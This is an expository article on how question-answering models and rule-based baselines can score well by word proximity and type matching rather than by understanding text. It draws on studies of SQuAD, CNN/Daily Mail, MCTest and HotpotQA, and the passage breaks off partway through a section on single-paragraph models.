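# Shortcut solutions in question answering: how models score well by word proximity instead of the structure of the text

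## What a question-answering test measures and what counts as a shortcut

In question answering, a computer program receives a question in ordinary language, usually with a text, and has to return the answer. Researchers use the task to test reading, because correct answers about a passage that is new to the program look like evidence that it has worked out what the passage says. Research groups compare their systems on benchmarks, which are large collections of questions with known answers and an agreed way of scoring. Most of these systems are neural networks, which learn from thousands of worked examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Researchers call a trained network a model.

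A shortcut is a simple rule that gives the right answer on most items of a dataset but not in general. For example, many reading questions can be answered correctly by picking the candidate answer that appears closest in the passage to the words of the question. A model that does only this can score well while ignoring how the statements in the text fit together. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it does. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for large language models, notes that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

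### Questions, answers and scores

In extractive question answering, the answer is a stretch of words copied from a given passage. The best-known dataset of this kind is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and to highlight each answer in the text. They asked the workers to write questions in their own words and disabled copying and pasting on the web page. For example, one paragraph describes precipitation as water that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

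A fill-in-the-blank, or cloze, question leaves out a word or name from a sentence, and the reader must supply it. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, made about a million of these from the bullet-point summaries that CNN and the Daily Mail attach to their news stories. Some blanks, such as "helps you beat breast X", can be filled without reading the article. To prevent this, the researchers replaced every name with an arbitrary marker such as "ent193" and reshuffled the markers each time. They concluded that performance on their data "truly measures reading comprehension capability". Their own figures give some reason to doubt this. The markers stop a model from relying on general knowledge, but it can still count mentions. A CNN story in the collection mentions about 26 different entities, yet the most frequently mentioned one is the right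 answer 30.5% of the time.

Multiple-choice tests supply the candidate answers. For *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) collected 97,687 questions from English examinations for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Each question has four options, one of them correct, and the researchers scored models by accuracy. They wanted options that need not appear in the passage, because when answers are copied from the text, a model can solve many questions by searching for matching words. But the options can also contain clues, and *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model can often pick the right option in popular benchmarks without seeing the question.

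Extracted answers need a different score because two people may highlight slightly different parts of the same sentence. SQuAD uses two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers whose wording is identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. If the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model returns "monsoon trough", exact match is 0. Leaving out "the", P is 2/2 and R is 2/4, so F1 is about 0.67. When a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions. People scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set, losing points mostly over inessential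 words like "movement of".

Neither score would mean much if the model had trained on the same questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore split the articles at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for the final test. The test questions are new, but they come from the same workers, instructions and encyclopedia as the training questions, so the two sets share any regularities these produce. An out-of-distribution test takes its items from a different source than the training data, where those regularities may not hold.

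### Intended solutions and shortcuts

The intended solution is the method a test's makers meant it to require. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example to show why a test drawn from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish the intended solution from a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. All three also pass any test made from pictures of the same kind. The network had learned location, and it did no better than chance when the shapes were moved. Shape was the intended rule only because the experimenters wanted it to be;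 nothing in the training pictures marked it as such.

Two shortcuts are common in reading tests. The proximity heuristic chooses the candidate nearest in the passage to words from the question. Type matching chooses a candidate of the expected type, such as a date for a "when" question. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe a rule that combines the two. In their example, the question is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage first mentions building activity in palaces and churches, and a later sentence lists three buildings, each followed by its dates in brackets. A reader would connect the two sentences, but the rule can find the correct answer, 1688–1692, just by taking the dates beside the church's name. The rule helps less with a question about the date of the record low temperature in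 Fresno, because the passage gives the date of the record high and then, after "while", the date of the low. FastQA, the model that Weissenborn and colleagues built, answered that question incorrectly.

*Look to the Right* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) measures how far an answer is from the overlap words, which are the words that occur in both the question and the passage. If an overlap word is word number j in the passage and the answer runs from word s to word e, the overlap word's offset is j − s when it comes before the answer, j − e when it comes after, and 0 when it lies inside. The relative position of the answer is the offset closest to zero. For example, one SQuAD passage contains "This changed in 1924", and the question asks "in what year" something happened. The overlap word "in" comes directly before the answer, "1924", so the relative position is −1. In SQuAD's training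 set, relative positions cluster around zero.

Once someone has written a shortcut as a rule, a program can use it to sort a dataset. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) divide datasets into examples that a given shortcut solves and anti-shortcut examples, on which it fails.

Multi-hop questions are meant to require more than matching, because the intended solution joins two or more separately stated facts. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" One text identifies the singer as Thom Yorke, whom the paper calls the bridge entity, and another gives his date of birth. A compositional method answers one part of such a question and uses the result to answer the next. Yang and colleagues built their dataset because most SQuAD questions can be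 answered by matching the question with a single sentence. They also found that a question can mention two things without requiring two facts. For example, "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" can be answered from the article on Iron Maiden alone, so they suggest asking whether the two bands come from the same country.

### The key and the box

A smaller example compares the proximity heuristic with the compositional method. It uses the question "In which room is the key?" and two passages.

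Passage A: "The key is in the box. The box is in the kitchen. The lamp is in the garage."

Passage B: "The key is in the box. The lamp is in the garage. The box is in the kitchen."

The passages state the same three facts, and the key is in the kitchen in both. Type matching rules out the box, which is not a room, and leaves the kitchen and the garage. The proximity heuristic then picks the room that is fewer words away from "key" in the text. The compositional method looks up where the key is (the box), then where the box is (the kitchen), and stops because a kitchen is a room.

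| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from "key" to "kitchen" | 10 words | 16 words |
| Distance from "key" to "garage" | 16 words | 10 words |
| Answer by proximity | kitchen | garage |
| Answer by following key, box, kitchen | kitchen | kitchen |

The count starts from "key" because the definition in *Look to the Right* would give both rooms the same relative position, −1. That definition includes function words, and "the" occurs in the question and directly before both "kitchen" and "garage".

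If a test has 100 passages, all in the order of passage A, a model that counts words and a model that follows the chain both score 100%. Two methods that agree on every item of a test get the same score. Nobody can tell from that score which method a model uses, and adding more passages in the same order would not change that.

When the shortcut and the structure of the text give different answers on only some passages, the total score can hide which one a model uses. With 90 passages in order A and 10 in order B, the word-counting model scores 90%. A model that follows the chain but makes a random mistake on one passage in ten also scores about 90%. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) point out that on real data, a model that relies on superficial cues can reach a good average F1 if the cues are right most of the time. The two models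 differ in where they make mistakes. The word-counting model fails on all ten B passages and no others, which is the reason to score anti-shortcut examples separately.

Weissenborn and colleagues inspected FastQA's answers by hand and found that their combined rule covered about 44 of 50 correct answers, and that about 35 of 55 errors could come directly from applying it. Careful reading would have produced the correct answers but not the errors, so the correct answers are weak evidence that the model follows the rule and the errors are stronger evidence.

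In practice, models with nearly equal scores can behave differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On questions from the training source, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. Judging sentence pairs is a different task from question answering, but in both tasks different methods can produce similar scores, so a score is not enough to identify the method.

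A test rules out only the shortcuts that fail on it. Answering both A and B correctly would rule out counting from "key", but it would not show that a model follows chains, because the rule "name the room that shares a sentence with the word *box*" also gives the correct answer to both.

### Permitting a shortcut, using it, and lacking the ability

People discussing shortcuts often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a dataset permits a shortcut, that a model uses it, and that the model lacks the intended ability.

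The direct way to test whether a dataset permits a shortcut is to apply the rule and count the correct answers, which does not require a neural network. A positive result shows that the dataset permits that shortcut, but a negative one does not rule out others. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, give an example from natural language inference, the sentence-pair task on which McCoy and colleagues trained BERT. Researchers had hidden the first sentence and classed as "hard" the items that a model could not solve from the second sentence alone. Given the second sentence and one extra word, a model solved 15% of those items.

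Testing whether a model uses a shortcut requires items on which the shortcut and the intended solution lead to different answers. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, ran such a test on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. On a standard sentence-pair dataset, RoBERTa reached 70% accuracy when trained and tested on the second sentence alone, and 91% with both, so the dataset made a shortcut possible. The researchers then took items that simple models had solved and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed, leaving the second sentence as it was. A model that read only the second sentence would repeat its old label, which was now wrong. The RoBERTa model trained on both sentences scored between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% on the sixth, where "neutral" became "implied".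 So on most of these items, the model was not using the shortcut, even though its training data made it possible.

The hardest of these claims to support is that a model lacks the intended ability. A model that wrongly answers "garage" for passage B may do so because counting words was enough for everything in its training set. The same network might follow the chain after training on passages in both orders. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology and recommend never attributing to high-level abilities what shortcut learning can adequately explain. They add that this does not imply that networks cannot acquire such abilities.

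Memorised test items are a separate problem. A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers in its training text and repeat the answers from memory. Writing new questions in the same style removes this advantage, but a shortcut still works on them. Some tests cannot distinguish the two. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) measures how much accuracy models keep after the nouns are removed from the test items, and a model could still answer correctly by using either a shortcut or a remembered answer.

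## Rule-based programs that answer by word distance

Researchers who publish a new reading test often include a baseline, a simple method whose score other systems should beat. Several of these baselines measure the distance in the passage between a candidate answer and words from the question, and they learn little or nothing from examples.

### The MCTest program

For *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) paid online workers to write 660 short stories that a seven-year-old could understand. Each story has four questions with four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. MC160 contains 160 of the stories, and MC500 contains the other 500. To stop programs from solving the test by matching words, the researchers asked the workers to make at least two questions per story depend on more than one sentence, and to use words from the story in the wrong options.

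Their own baseline does nothing but match words and measure distances. It works as follows:

1. For each option, the program pools the different words of the question and the option into one set.
2. It slides a window along the story, as many words long as the set has members. In each window, it adds up a weight for every word that belongs to the set. The weight is log(1 + 1/C), where C is the number of times the word occurs in the story, so rare words count for more. The highest total is the option's window score.
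3. It finds the smallest distance in the story between a question word and an option word, where neighbouring words have distance 1. It skips very common words such as "the", and option words that also occur in the question. It divides this distance by the length of the story minus one, which gives a distance score between 0 and 1. If the story contains no usable word from the question or from the option, the distance score is 1.
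4. It subtracts the distance score from the window score and chooses the option with the highest result.

One example is the passage "Ann has a kite and Ben has a drum", with the question "Which of the two toys does Ann have?" and the options "kite" and "drum". The question has eight different words and each option adds one, so the window is nine words long and covers the whole passage. Only "Ann" and the option match words in the passage. Each occurs once and has the weight log 2, or about 0.69, so both options get a window score of 1.39 and the answer depends on the distance score. The table also gives the results for the same question about Ben.

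| Question about | Option | Window score | Distance score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | kite | 1.39 | 3/8 = 0.38 | **1.01** |
| Ann | drum | 1.39 | 8/8 = 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Ben | kite | 1.39 | 2/8 = 0.25 | **1.14** |
| Ben | drum | 1.39 | 3/8 = 0.38 | 1.01 |

The program answers correctly for Ann but wrongly picks the kite for Ben, because "kite" is two words before "Ben" and "drum" is three words after. The program cannot detect that "and" starts a new statement.

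On the real stories, the distance score helped more often than it hurt. These are the percentages of test questions that Richardson and colleagues report, with the workers' own labels for how many sentences a question needs:

| Test questions | Window only | Window minus distance |
|---|---|---|
| MC160, one sentence | 64.29 | 75.89 |
| MC160, several sentences | 48.44 | 57.81 |
| MC160, all | 55.83 | 66.25 |
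| MC500, one sentence | 51.10 | 57.35 |
| MC500, several sentences | 51.83 | 56.10 |
| MC500, all | 51.50 | 56.67 |

The researchers also tried a program for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one text implies another. They turned each question and option into a statement, such as "James pulled pudding off of the shelves in the grocery store", and chose the statement that the story was most likely to imply. This method is much closer to the intended solution, but it scored lower than the distance program on both MC160 (59.79%) and MC500 (53.52%).

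The published algorithm contains a mistake. On the project's web page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, the researchers explain that the program should find the smallest distance for each question word separately and then average the results. In the example above, only one question word occurs in the passage, so both versions give the same result. The researchers also changed the program to give partial credit for ties and multiply the distance score by 10 or 11 before subtracting it. With these changes, adding distance raises the score from 58.26% to 68.02% on MC160 and from 54.28% to 59.93% on MC500. The gains are about as large as before, so they do not depend on the mistake.

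### Questions that need several sentences

The gain on questions marked as needing several sentences is harder to explain, because the researchers had included these questions to defeat word matching. With the distance score, the program answered 12 more of the 128 questions correctly on MC160 and 14 more of the 328 on MC500. These gains are smaller than those on single-sentence questions.

Later results suggest that the workers' labels, which simply marked each question as needing one sentence or several, do mean something, so unreliable labels are a less likely explanation. Liu and Lee (2020), in *Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering*, trained a BERT model to extract answers on SQuAD, ran it on the MC500 stories and chose the option whose spelling was most similar to the extracted answer. This method got 80.9% of the single-sentence questions right and 49.8% of the others. If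 the labels were mostly noise, the two figures should be close.

It is more likely that a question can need two sentences even when the right option is the one closest to the question's words. In passage A about the key, for example, the kitchen is both the right answer and the nearest room. Asking for questions that need several sentences controls what a reader has to do, but the answer can still appear anywhere in the text.

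Better word matching raised the scores further. In *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015) ran the window over each story many times, with lengths from 2 to 30 words, and added rules for negation and pronouns. Their program scored 72.19% on MC160 and 62.67% on MC500. They attribute the lower score on MC500 to a rule that Richardson and colleagues introduced for that set, which requires at least two wrong options to appear in the story if the right one does.

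### Word distance on news stories

The CNN and Daily Mail questions are summary sentences with a name left out. Hermann and colleagues wrote a different distance rule for these, called the word distance benchmark. The program lines up the question with the article so that the blank falls on a mention of a candidate. For each question word, it then measures the distance between where the word would fall in the article and the nearest place it actually appears. It adds up these distances, counting each as at most 8, and picks the candidate with the lowest total. The researchers chose the limit of 8 by trying values on held-out data, and it is the only part of the program set using examples.

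Suppose the question is "X won the race in Rome" and the article reads "Smith won the short race in Rome. Jones came second." If the blank is aligned with "Smith", the words "won" and "the" match their positions in the question, while "race", "in" and "Rome" are each one place too far to the right, for a total of 3. If the blank is aligned with "Jones", the same five words are each six or seven places off, for a total of 32. Without the limit of 8, a single question word that occurs only at the other end of a long article could outweigh all the others.

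Hermann and colleagues compared this rule with a program that used a frame-semantic parser, which identifies who did what to whom. Given "X loves Suse", the program searches the article for a statement that someone loves Suse. They also trained several neural networks, including the Attentive Reader, which learns how much weight to give each word of the article for a given question.

| Test accuracy (%) | CNN | Daily Mail |
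|---|---|---|
| Most frequent name in the article | 33.2 | 25.5 |
| Frame-semantic parser | 40.2 | 35.5 |
| Word distance benchmark | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| Attentive Reader | 63.0 | 69.0 |

The researchers had expected the parser to beat the distance rule. They say it did not because it missed many relations, partly due to the clipped language of the summaries, and could not easily combine several sentences. The distance rule benefited from summaries that reuse the article's wording, especially in the Daily Mail. For example, one question reads "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown", and the article has "he is good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". The comparison is therefore weak evidence about distance and structure in general, because the text favoured the distance rule and put the parser at a disadvantage.

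Results on a different test support the explanation about shared wording. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) took 21 consecutive sentences from children's books and removed a word from the last one. That sentence continues the story rather than summarising it, so it is less likely to repeat earlier phrases. When the missing word was a name, the distance rule picked it from ten candidates 39.8% of the time, compared with 33.5% for choosing the most frequent candidate. The distance rule's lead was 6 points, compared with 18 on CNN and 30 on the Daily Mail.

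Hermann and colleagues predicted that the rule would do significantly worse on real questions than on sentences with a blank. In *QUASAR*, Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen (2017) tested a version of it on trivia questions, with sentences from web pages as the text. Since these questions have no blank to line up, the program added up the distances from each candidate to the question's words. When the answer was present in the text, the rule found it 8.2% of the time. On fill-in-the-blank questions about software, a version closer to the original did so 24.9% of the time. This fits the prediction, but the text had changed as well as the form of the question. It was a collection of separate sentences from different pages, and the distance between words from two unrelated pages means very little. SQuAD has real questions about a single connected paragraph, and in the results below, nearness is a much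 better guide to its answers.

### What the news questions require

To find out how much understanding the news questions require, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, sorted 100 random CNN questions by hand. In 13, the words around the blank also surrounded the answer in the article. In 41, a single sentence of the article paraphrased the question. In 19, the article gave only partial clues, such as a word or concept it shared with the question. Only 2 required information from several sentences. The remaining 25 were ambiguous, very hard or spoiled by errors in the automatic step that replaced names with markers.

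Hermann and colleagues had written that most of the questions needed several sentences to answer. In a sample of 100, only 2% did. A sample of that size leaves some uncertainty, but not enough to explain the difference. If one sentence is usually enough, a program that finds the passage most similar to the question and takes a name from it will often be right.

Chen and colleagues then trained a classifier on a few simple features of each candidate answer, including its frequency, its first position, its distance from the question's words and whether the words next to it match those next to the blank. Some features came from a grammatical parser. The classifier answered 67.9% of the CNN test questions correctly, more than any of Hermann and colleagues' neural networks. When the researchers removed features one at a time, accuracy on the development questions fell from 67.1% to 60.5% without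 the match between neighbouring words, to 63.7% without frequency and to 65.4% without word distance.

Nearness could still be important despite the small loss from removing word distance, because matching a candidate's neighbours also tests nearness, within one or two words, and can replace much of the missing information. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about a network by Hill and colleagues that used only the five-word stretches around each candidate and around the blank. Its best single version scored 66.8% on CNN, again more than the Attentive Reader, which used the whole article.

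Chen and colleagues' neural network did better still, scoring up to 73.6% on CNN. On the hand-sorted questions, most of its advantage over the classifier came from paraphrases, where it got 39 of 41 right and the classifier got 32. The network was better at recognising that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, which is a real part of reading. Only two questions needed several sentences, and each system got one right. The dataset has too few such questions to show whether the network could also combine facts.

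### Question words in SQuAD

Weissenborn and colleagues based models on their combination of type matching and proximity, the rule that finds the dates of St. Kazimierz Church. Their first model follows the rule closely, giving two scores to every stretch of up to ten words in the passage. The type score compares the stretch with the part of the question that states the kind of answer expected, such as "when" or "what year". The context score depends on how many question words occur in the 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. The model averages over words and mostly ignores their order, an approach known as a bag of words.

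The bag-of-words model reached an F1 of 56.2 on SQuAD's development questions, compared with 51.0 for an earlier system by Rajpurkar and colleagues that used many hand-designed features. It scored only 36.6 on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN stories, so the rule's success depends a good deal on the dataset.

The researchers' second model, FastQA, uses a recurrent network, which processes the passage word by word and keeps a running record of what came before. In the simplest version, the model uses the question only when it chooses an answer, after the network has processed the passage. This version scored an F1 of 58.2. The score rose to 71.8 when the researchers added one number to each word of the passage, 1 if the word also occurs in the question and 0 if not. With a second, weighted version of this number and a few refinements, FastQA reached 77.1 on the official test, when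 the best score on the public ranking was 77.9.

A gain of almost 14 points from a single binary flag shows that the positions of the question's words carry much information about where the answer is, but not that the network computes distances. Weissenborn and colleagues offer another explanation: a network without access to the question has to retain information about everything in the passage, and the flag marks what to retain. Knowing which parts of a text the question mentions would also help a careful reader.

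The better evidence for the rule is that it could explain most of the errors checked by hand. One error was on a question about which religion the Yuan government discouraged to support Buddhism. According to the passage, Buddhism, especially Tibetan Buddhism, flourished, although Taoism endured persecution. FastQA took its answer from the words "Tibetan Buddhism", which are of the right type and close to a word from the question, but name the religion that the government supported.

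This check is limited because the people who judged whether an error fitted the rule had also proposed the rule, and more than a third of the errors did not fit. They also concluded that other models of the time had probably learned much the same rule, but they based this on the models' similar scores, which are weaker evidence.

### Is nearness a legitimate cue?

There is a case for using distance, because writers do put related words close together. Dates follow the name of the building they belong to, and verbs stand near their subjects. *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) states the assumption behind the MCTest program, that a statement is more likely to be correct if its words stand closer together in the text. This is generally true of ordinary prose. Engineers also relied on it deliberately. Weissenborn and colleagues note that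 traditional question-answering systems often contained rules like theirs, and they cite one from 1999. Even the network with the highest MC500 score on the MCTest web page, 71.00%, had distance built in. *A Parallel-Hierarchical Model for Machine Comprehension on Sparse Data* (2016) explains that the network slides a window over the story and learns how much weight to give each position in the window.

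The objection is convincing for a search tool, because if the user wants a likely answer quickly, a fast rule that is usually right is a good one. It is less convincing for a test of reading, because nearness is only a hint about which words belong together, and the sentence's meaning can override it. In "Ann has a kite and Ben has a drum", the word "kite" is nearer to "Ben" than to "Ann", but any competent reader would know that the kite is Ann's. Readers may well use nearness to decide where to look, but they then check the statement they find there, which the distance programs do not do.

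Smith and colleagues list the kinds of question for which word distance is not enough. Their system answered only 34% of the negated questions in MC500 correctly, compared with 66% of all questions, even with a special rule for negation and help from an entailment program. However, there were only 29 negated questions. They also describe a story in which John is at the beach and later goes home. To answer "What did John do at home?", a program has to know that everything after he goes home happens there, whether or not the word "home" is nearby.

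The objection justifies using distance as one cue among several, and some networks may use it that way. Hermann and colleagues looked at which words the Attentive Reader weighted most heavily, and thought it combined paraphrases and pronouns with rough indicators such as the proximity of question words. But the objection does not justify treating a score as evidence of reading when distance alone would have produced most of it. Including enough questions on which the nearest candidate is wrong is a better remedy than removing every link between distance and answers, which would make the text unnatural.

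### What a baseline score proves

A high baseline score shows that a model can answer many of a dataset's questions without representing what sentences mean. The MCTest program answers 57% of the MC500 questions this way. A low score shows only that the particular rule works poorly. On the trivia questions in *QUASAR*, the distance rule found 8.2% of the answers present in the text, while choosing the most frequent candidate not mentioned in the question found 34.2%. Testing only the distance rule would have made the dataset seem much more resistant to shortcuts than it is. Lai and colleagues report that the MCTest window program, without the distance score, gets 32.2% on RACE, where guessing gives 25%. RACE is harder for that program, but its answer options may still contain clues.

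We can infer much less from the baseline about a model with a similar or higher score. On CNN, the distance rule is right on 50.9% of the questions and the Attentive Reader on 63.0%. Since these figures add up to 113.9%, both must be right on at least 13.9% of the questions, but they could both be right on as many as 50.9%. At the low extreme, the network succeeds mostly where the rule fails, and at the high extreme, it gets everything the rule gets and some more. Only a question-by-question comparison can distinguish these cases. Richardson and colleagues encouraged other researchers to publish their systems' scores for every option, partly to allow such comparisons.

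*DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) collects multiple-choice questions about dialogues from English examinations. The word-distance program from MCTest scored 44.6% on them, where guessing gives about 33%, and three neural networks scored between 39.8% and 45.5%. Sun and colleagues describe these networks as relying mainly on surface information, which may be right, but the similar total scores do not establish it.

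A large gap between a model's score and the distance program's is more informative. On the Chinese examination questions in *Investigating Prior Knowledge for Challenging Chinese Machine Reading Comprehension*, the distance program scores 43.1% and BERT 64.5%. At least 21% of all the questions must therefore be ones that BERT got right and the distance program got wrong. BERT could have answered them by understanding the text or by using a shortcut that nobody had yet written as a program.

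## Tests that remove part of the input

Unlike a comparison between a model and a written rule, a partial-input test can detect shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet. The researcher deletes information that the intended solution needs and counts how often the model still answers correctly. If it does so more often than guessing would explain, it has another way to find the answers, so the items did not require the intended solution.

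Suppose we remove the first sentence of the passage about the key, leaving "The box is in the kitchen. The lamp is in the garage." The text no longer gives the key's location, so guessing at random between the two rooms is right half the time. If a model names the correct room for 90 of 100 such passages, the passages must contain another clue. The test doesn't identify that clue, which could be that the correct room always comes first.

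Some researchers test the dataset by training a new model on the reduced items, so that it can learn any clues that remain. Others test a particular model, already trained on complete items, by giving it the reduced ones to see what it does when information is missing.

### Removing the question or the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed either the whole question or the whole passage. For the passage-only test, they gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer. For the question-only test, they replaced the passage with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. The table shows some of their results, as F1 for SQuAD and as accuracy for the other datasets.

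| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's books, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's books, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

The children's book questions come from Hill and colleagues. When the missing word was a verb, the network did slightly better without the story. Each Who-did-What question is the first sentence of a news article with a person's name removed, and the passage is another article about the same event. A network that was never given the right question still chose the correct person 52.2% of the time, from 3.5 candidates on average. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the models memorised facts about particular people, which the name markers in the CNN data prevent. On CNN, the passage-only score of 38.3% is not far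 above the 33.2% that Hermann and colleagues got by always choosing the most frequent name.

SQuAD looks much better, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually carefully designed. But their test could not have detected the proximity heuristic, because looking for the question's words in the passage requires both the question and the passage. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* warns about this kind of limitation. Researchers have to remove less of the input to find such shortcuts.

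### Cutting the question short

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (2018), Sugawara, Inui and colleagues kept the passage and cut the question to its first few words. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. Given only the word "When", the network still answered "November 2014", the only date in the passage.

The researchers trained networks on complete questions from 12 datasets, then tested them on shortened ones. The average question had about 12 words. The figures below are F1 for the first three datasets and accuracy for the other two, where guessing gives 25%.

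| Dataset | Full question | First 4 words | First 2 words | First word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| WikiHop | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| RACE | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |

WikiHop is a multi-hop dataset whose questions consist of a one-word relation followed by a name, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". Without the name, the question doesn't specify whose citizenship to find, yet the network's score drops by less than two points.

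The row for MCTest is flat for a different reason. With the full question, the network scores 34.3%, far below the 57% to 66% that Richardson and colleagues' word-distance program scores on the same stories. When removing words barely changes a network's score, the questions may not require those words, or the network may never have learned to use them. Partial-input results are therefore most informative when the model does well on the full input.

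Sugawara and colleagues also tested how well word matching alone locates the answer. For each question, a program picked the passage sentence that shared the most words with it, ignoring very common words and word endings. In SQuAD, this sentence contained the answer to 76.3% of the questions, although the average passage has five sentences. The network's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the rest. In RACE, the most similar sentence contained the best match for the answer for only 23.2% of the questions, and the network did no better on those than on the rest.

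The researchers then called a question hard if the network scored zero when given only the question's first two words and the answer was not in the passage sentence most similar to the question. Only 15.7% of SQuAD questions met both conditions, and on these the network's F1 fell from 77.2 to 45.2. Some of that drop comes from selecting questions the network had already failed with two words. On MCTest, the network got 4.3% of the hard questions right, far below the score expected from guessing. It had answered all of these wrongly from two words, and it evidently gave much the same answers when it saw the rest.

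Labelling by hand gives better evidence that the easy and hard questions differ. Sugawara and colleagues labelled 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset without knowing which were which. In SQuAD, matching words was enough to answer 59% of the valid easy questions and 22% of the valid hard ones. Hard questions required background knowledge more often than easy ones in 10 of the 12 datasets, and they required information from several sentences more often in 10 of the 12 as well. The researchers advise against just keeping the hard questions as a new test, because selecting them this way could introduce new biases.

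*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) repeated the experiment with BERT and found the same pattern as in older networks. On questions that people had typed into Google, BERT's F1 was 73.5 with the full question, 61.4 with the first half and 50.3 with the first word. Part of the score on shortened questions may come from questions that have no answer in the passage, since a model gets credit for returning nothing. A simple program that returned the first person for "who", the first date for "when" and so on reached 35.9. Choosing an answer of the right type can therefore account for many of the correct answers, but not all.

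### HotpotQA and the bonobo

Multi-hop questions should be harder than single-hop questions to answer with part of the input removed, because the answer depends on connecting several facts. Shortcuts also save the most work on multi-hop questions, since they can skip a whole step.

Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They showed a paid worker the paragraphs from two articles, one of which linked to the other, and asked for a question that required both. In about a quarter of the tasks, workers instead wrote a question comparing two similar things, such as two basketball players. Workers also marked the sentences that determine the answer, called supporting facts. In the usual version of the test, each question comes with ten paragraphs in random order. Two are the ones the worker saw, and eight are distractors that a search program chose because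 their wording resembles the question.

To keep easy questions out of the test, the researchers moved 18,089 questions, most of them answerable from one paragraph, into the training set. For development and testing, they used only questions that their model could not answer with confidence. They checked a sample of the development questions by hand and judged 92.0% to be multi-hop. The dataset is still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026), for example, compares question-answering systems on 500 of its questions.

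Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, print one question with all ten paragraphs. It asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala was set up to protect. The intended solution has two steps:

1. The paragraph on the Lomako Forest Reserve explains that the reserve protects the habitat of the bonobo.
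2. The paragraph on the bonobo gives its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee".

A model that uses type matching needs only the second paragraph and can ignore the reserve. The question asks for the former name of an animal, and only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal. In that paragraph, the answer comes directly after the words "formerly called".

The distractors do not prevent the shortcut, because the search program chose them by matching the most distinctive words in the question, which are French. It returned eight paragraphs that contain "réserve naturelle" and describe nature reserves, islands and a French village. These would confuse a reader who was looking for the right reserve, but a model that uses the shortcut does not need to find it. If one of them described another ape that had changed its name, type matching would leave two candidates, and a model would need the paragraph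 on the reserve to choose between them.

### One paragraph or one sentence at a time

To find out how many questions are like this, Min and colleagues built a version of BERT that cannot combine paragraphs. It reads each of the ten paragraphs separately, produces an answer, and estimates how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer. It returns the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. This model reached an F1 of 67.08 on the development questions. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time, which could combine paragraphs, scored 69.76 on the official test.

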